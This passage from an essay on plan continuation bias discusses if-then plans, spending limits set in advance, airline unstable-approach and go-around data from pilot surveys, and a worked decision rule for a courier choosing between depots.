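The disappointing feedback covered only the first ten screens, so people who had just done well on the next ten had a good reason to keep their strategy. Those with a plan to switch did not take this into account, while those with a plan to think apparently did. The evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.07), with only about 23 people in each cell of the table. No strategy was better than another, so the study measured willingness to switch but could not test whether switching was wise.

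In an earlier pilot study, people with a plan to switch were no more dissatisfied with their strategy than the others were, but more of them gave up the strategy. The plan seems to have changed how they responded to disappointment.

The two plans had different effects under time pressure. In the second study, 48 people at New York University imagined commuting to a new job by bus, train or car. Half planned to switch after bad feedback about their punctuality, and half planned to think. They learned that they had been late on five of the first ten days and seven of the next ten, and that their boss was unhappy with them. They then rated how likely they were to keep their way of travelling, and some had only 5.5 seconds to answer. The scores below run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean greater willingness to change.

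| | No time limit | 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to switch | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Plan to think | 4.58 | 4.08 |

Time pressure raised the score of people with a plan to switch by 1.31 standard deviations, a large effect. The score of people with a plan to think fell, but the change was not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to arousal, which makes simple responses easier and complex ones harder. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that 5.5 seconds leaves little time to think, though this wouldn't explain why people with a plan to switch became more willing to change.

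Each condition had only 12 people, who rated an imaginary commute. Everyone had some kind of if-then plan, so the study can't show whether a plan to think is better than no plan when time is short. It does give some reason to plan a definite action for triggers that will leave no time for thought.

### Limits set before starting

People often set a limit on time or money before they begin. Henderson and colleagues report that in a 1979 experiment by Brockner, Shaw and Rubin, 85% of participants set one without being told to. In the same experiment, people were less likely to withdraw when they could continue without deciding to. A limit should therefore work better if the project stops there unless someone decides to continue.

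A limit on total spending can stop a project that is worth finishing. Suppose a company allows £10 million for a plane that will be worth £12 million, and has spent it all when the engineers ask for another £1 million to finish. If the company keeps to its limit, it gives up a plane worth £12 million to save £1 million. This happens because the limit includes sunk costs.

If the company instead compares the plane's value only with the cost still to come, and the engineers ask for one last million every month, the project will pass every time, however much has already been spent. The total spent is evidence that the engineers' estimates are poor, so reaching the limit could prompt a new estimate, preferably from someone else.

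People can also reach a limit and ignore it. Airlines have studied this on a large scale because they set limits for every landing.

### Unstable approaches

SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* (2026) defines the bias as an unconscious tendency to continue with the original plan despite changing conditions. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) cites an official analysis of 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour played a part. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. According to *Continuation Bias*, almost 75% of those errors involved continuing as planned despite signs that another course might be better. A Flight Safety Foundation article also lists plan continuation bias among the most common themes in a study of 19 airline accidents.

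Accident reports leave out the crews who continued and landed safely, so they can't show how dangerous continuing usually is. Signs that look obvious to an investigator may have been hard for a busy pilot to recognise. Landings give better evidence, because airlines have a rule for when to abandon them and can check from flight data whether crews follow it.

As an aircraft descends to land, it passes through "gates", heights at which its speed, rate of descent, power, configuration and path must be within set limits. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, cites guidance that puts the gate at 1,000 feet above the airport when pilots must rely on instruments and at 500 feet when they can see. If the aircraft is outside the limits, the approach is unstable and the crew must break off the landing and climb away, which is called a "go-around".

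Flight crews are supposed to abandon the landing and go around if an approach is unstable, but they rarely do. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews continue 95% to 97% of those. At the higher figures, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would land from 388 of them and go around from 12. A couple of airlines said their crews followed the rule nearly every time, so the low go-around rate isn't inevitable.

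Breaking the rule can be dangerous. IATA counts unstable approaches as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. If 4% of approaches in those years were unstable, an unstable approach was about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. Some of that difference will be due to bad weather, which can both make an approach unstable and cause an accident.

But the 388 landings aren't all mistakes. Many unstable approaches carry little risk, and going around is risky too. Crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Going around also uses fuel, adds work for crews and controllers, and delays other flights, as *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) points out. A second crew that hadn't planned the landing might also decide to land if placed at the same height and speed. The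 97% therefore measures how often crews break the rule, which is different from how often they persist too long.

### Why crews continue

Blajev and Curtis draw on a survey of 2,340 pilots, who described a recent unstable approach. Some had both continued an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned them to recall one or the other. The table gives some of the pilots' average answers.

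| | Recalled going around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confident of being able to go around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Company pressure to land influenced us (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from other pilots influenced us (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| We should not have decided as we did (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The pilots who continued were just as confident that they could go around as those who did, and they reported no more company pressure. The main difference was that they saw less danger. Only 46% of them had discussed going around.

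Random assignment determined which kind of event pilots recalled, but not the conditions they had met. Pilots who recalled going around had more often met wind shear (20% against 13%) and slippery or otherwise contaminated runways (12% against 6%), so part of the difference in perceived danger may reflect a real difference in danger. Having gone around may also make pilots remember the approach as more dangerous.

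Pilots also thought the limits were unrealistic and expected little to happen if they broke them. Curtis told AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, that pilots made their own decisions because they knew management did little to oversee them. Fewer than half of the pilots who recalled continuing said their company reprimands crews for it. In a smaller survey of 128 managers, 37% disagreed that they debrief every crew that breaks the rule.

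Obeying the gates would not prevent every runway excursion, because just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown a stable approach and became unstable only during the landing itself. Crews can still go around until they deploy reverse thrust, but most standard callouts prompt them to decide earlier. Blajev and Curtis recommend calls that a pilot makes whether or not anything is wrong. If a pilot speaks only after seeing a problem, silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to mention it. Any rule triggered by a named event has the same weakness, because someone has to notice the event and be willing to report it.

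Campbell, Zaal and colleagues propose changing the rule so that crews outside the limits at 1,000 or 500 feet may correct the approach and continue, but must go around if they are still outside them at 300 feet. The later deadline would help crews avoid needless go-arounds, but leave them less time to carry out a necessary one. A plane descending at 700 feet a minute is about 43 seconds from touchdown at 500 feet and about 26 seconds at 300. Campbell, Zaal and Schroeder found that most pilots would accept the new criteria with minor changes, though many were uncomfortable with making the final check as low as 300 feet. Zaal, Campbell and colleagues add that some weather or runway conditions may call for different limits.

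Crews could also adjust a limit before they start. Blajev and Curtis give the example of a rule to go around unless the aircraft touches down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, a crew might agree before descending to allow ten seconds, if the company's guidelines permit it. The crew can then use its judgement while it has time to think, and still have a fixed limit during the landing.

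### Asking someone else

Of the pilots who recalled going around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who recalled continuing. The prompt may have led crews to go around, but a worse approach would make both a prompt and a go-around more likely.

A colleague in the cockpit has been following the same plan, so she doesn't judge it afresh either, and she may hesitate to challenge a captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts partly because an alert doesn't depend on anyone's rank or opinion. They think these alerts could be the most effective way to improve such decisions, but they base this on their analysis of the causes, not on a trial.

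A reviewer who had no part in the original decision has nothing to justify, but may still favor continuing. Most of the outsiders in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire would still have finished the radar-proof plane, but they knew it was almost complete. The courier could withhold such information by telling the reviewer where the van is, what it carries, what she has promised and what each depot offers, but not which depot she set out for. The reviewer would then be in the position of the second courier, who never chose A.

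### A rule for the courier

The courier sets out planning to turn for B if she is 20 minutes late at the halfway point. As before, A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 12, and turning loses her 3. Each further ten minutes of delay on the road to A loses her 1. The 20 minutes already lost will make her equally late at either depot, so she can leave them out of the comparison.

One morning she is late because of roadworks, which continue all the way to A and will hold her up for another 20 minutes. A is now worth 8 and B is worth 9, so she gains 1 by following the rule and switching to B. The next morning she is late because a lorry had broken down, but she has passed it and the road ahead is clear. A is still worth 10, so she loses 1 if she follows the rule and switches to B.

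She was 20 minutes late both times, so she can't use the trigger to tell the two mornings apart. She changes the response instead: "If I'm 20 minutes late at the halfway point, I'll ring the traffic line, and turn for B if the road ahead will add more than ten minutes." If the call loses her 0.2, then under the new rule she gains 0.8 on the morning of the roadworks and loses only 0.2 on the morning of the lorry.

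Whether the call is worthwhile depends on how often a late start to the journey means more delay ahead. Write p for the share of late mornings that are like the roadworks, and suppose the rest are like the lorry. Compared with always driving on, her average gain on a late morning is:

- Turn at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Ring first: p − 0.2

She should ring if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, drive on if it is lower, and turn if it is higher. If she sometimes reaches the turning with no time to ring, she can add an instruction to turn in that case if p is above 0.5 and otherwise drive on.

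She doesn't know p at first, so she keeps a record of her calls. If only 2 of the first 20 lead her to turn, she can wait until she is 30 minutes late before ringing. If 18 of them do, she can stop ringing and just turn.

Her record doesn't cover the mornings when she was on time and didn't ring. To find out what the rule misses, she can ring on one punctual morning in twenty, chosen at random, and ask depot B what it is paying as well. If each of these checks also loses her 0.2, the average loss is 0.01 per punctual morning. If she often finds a good reason to turn, she should lower the 20-minute threshold or add another trigger, such as a message that B has raised its payment.
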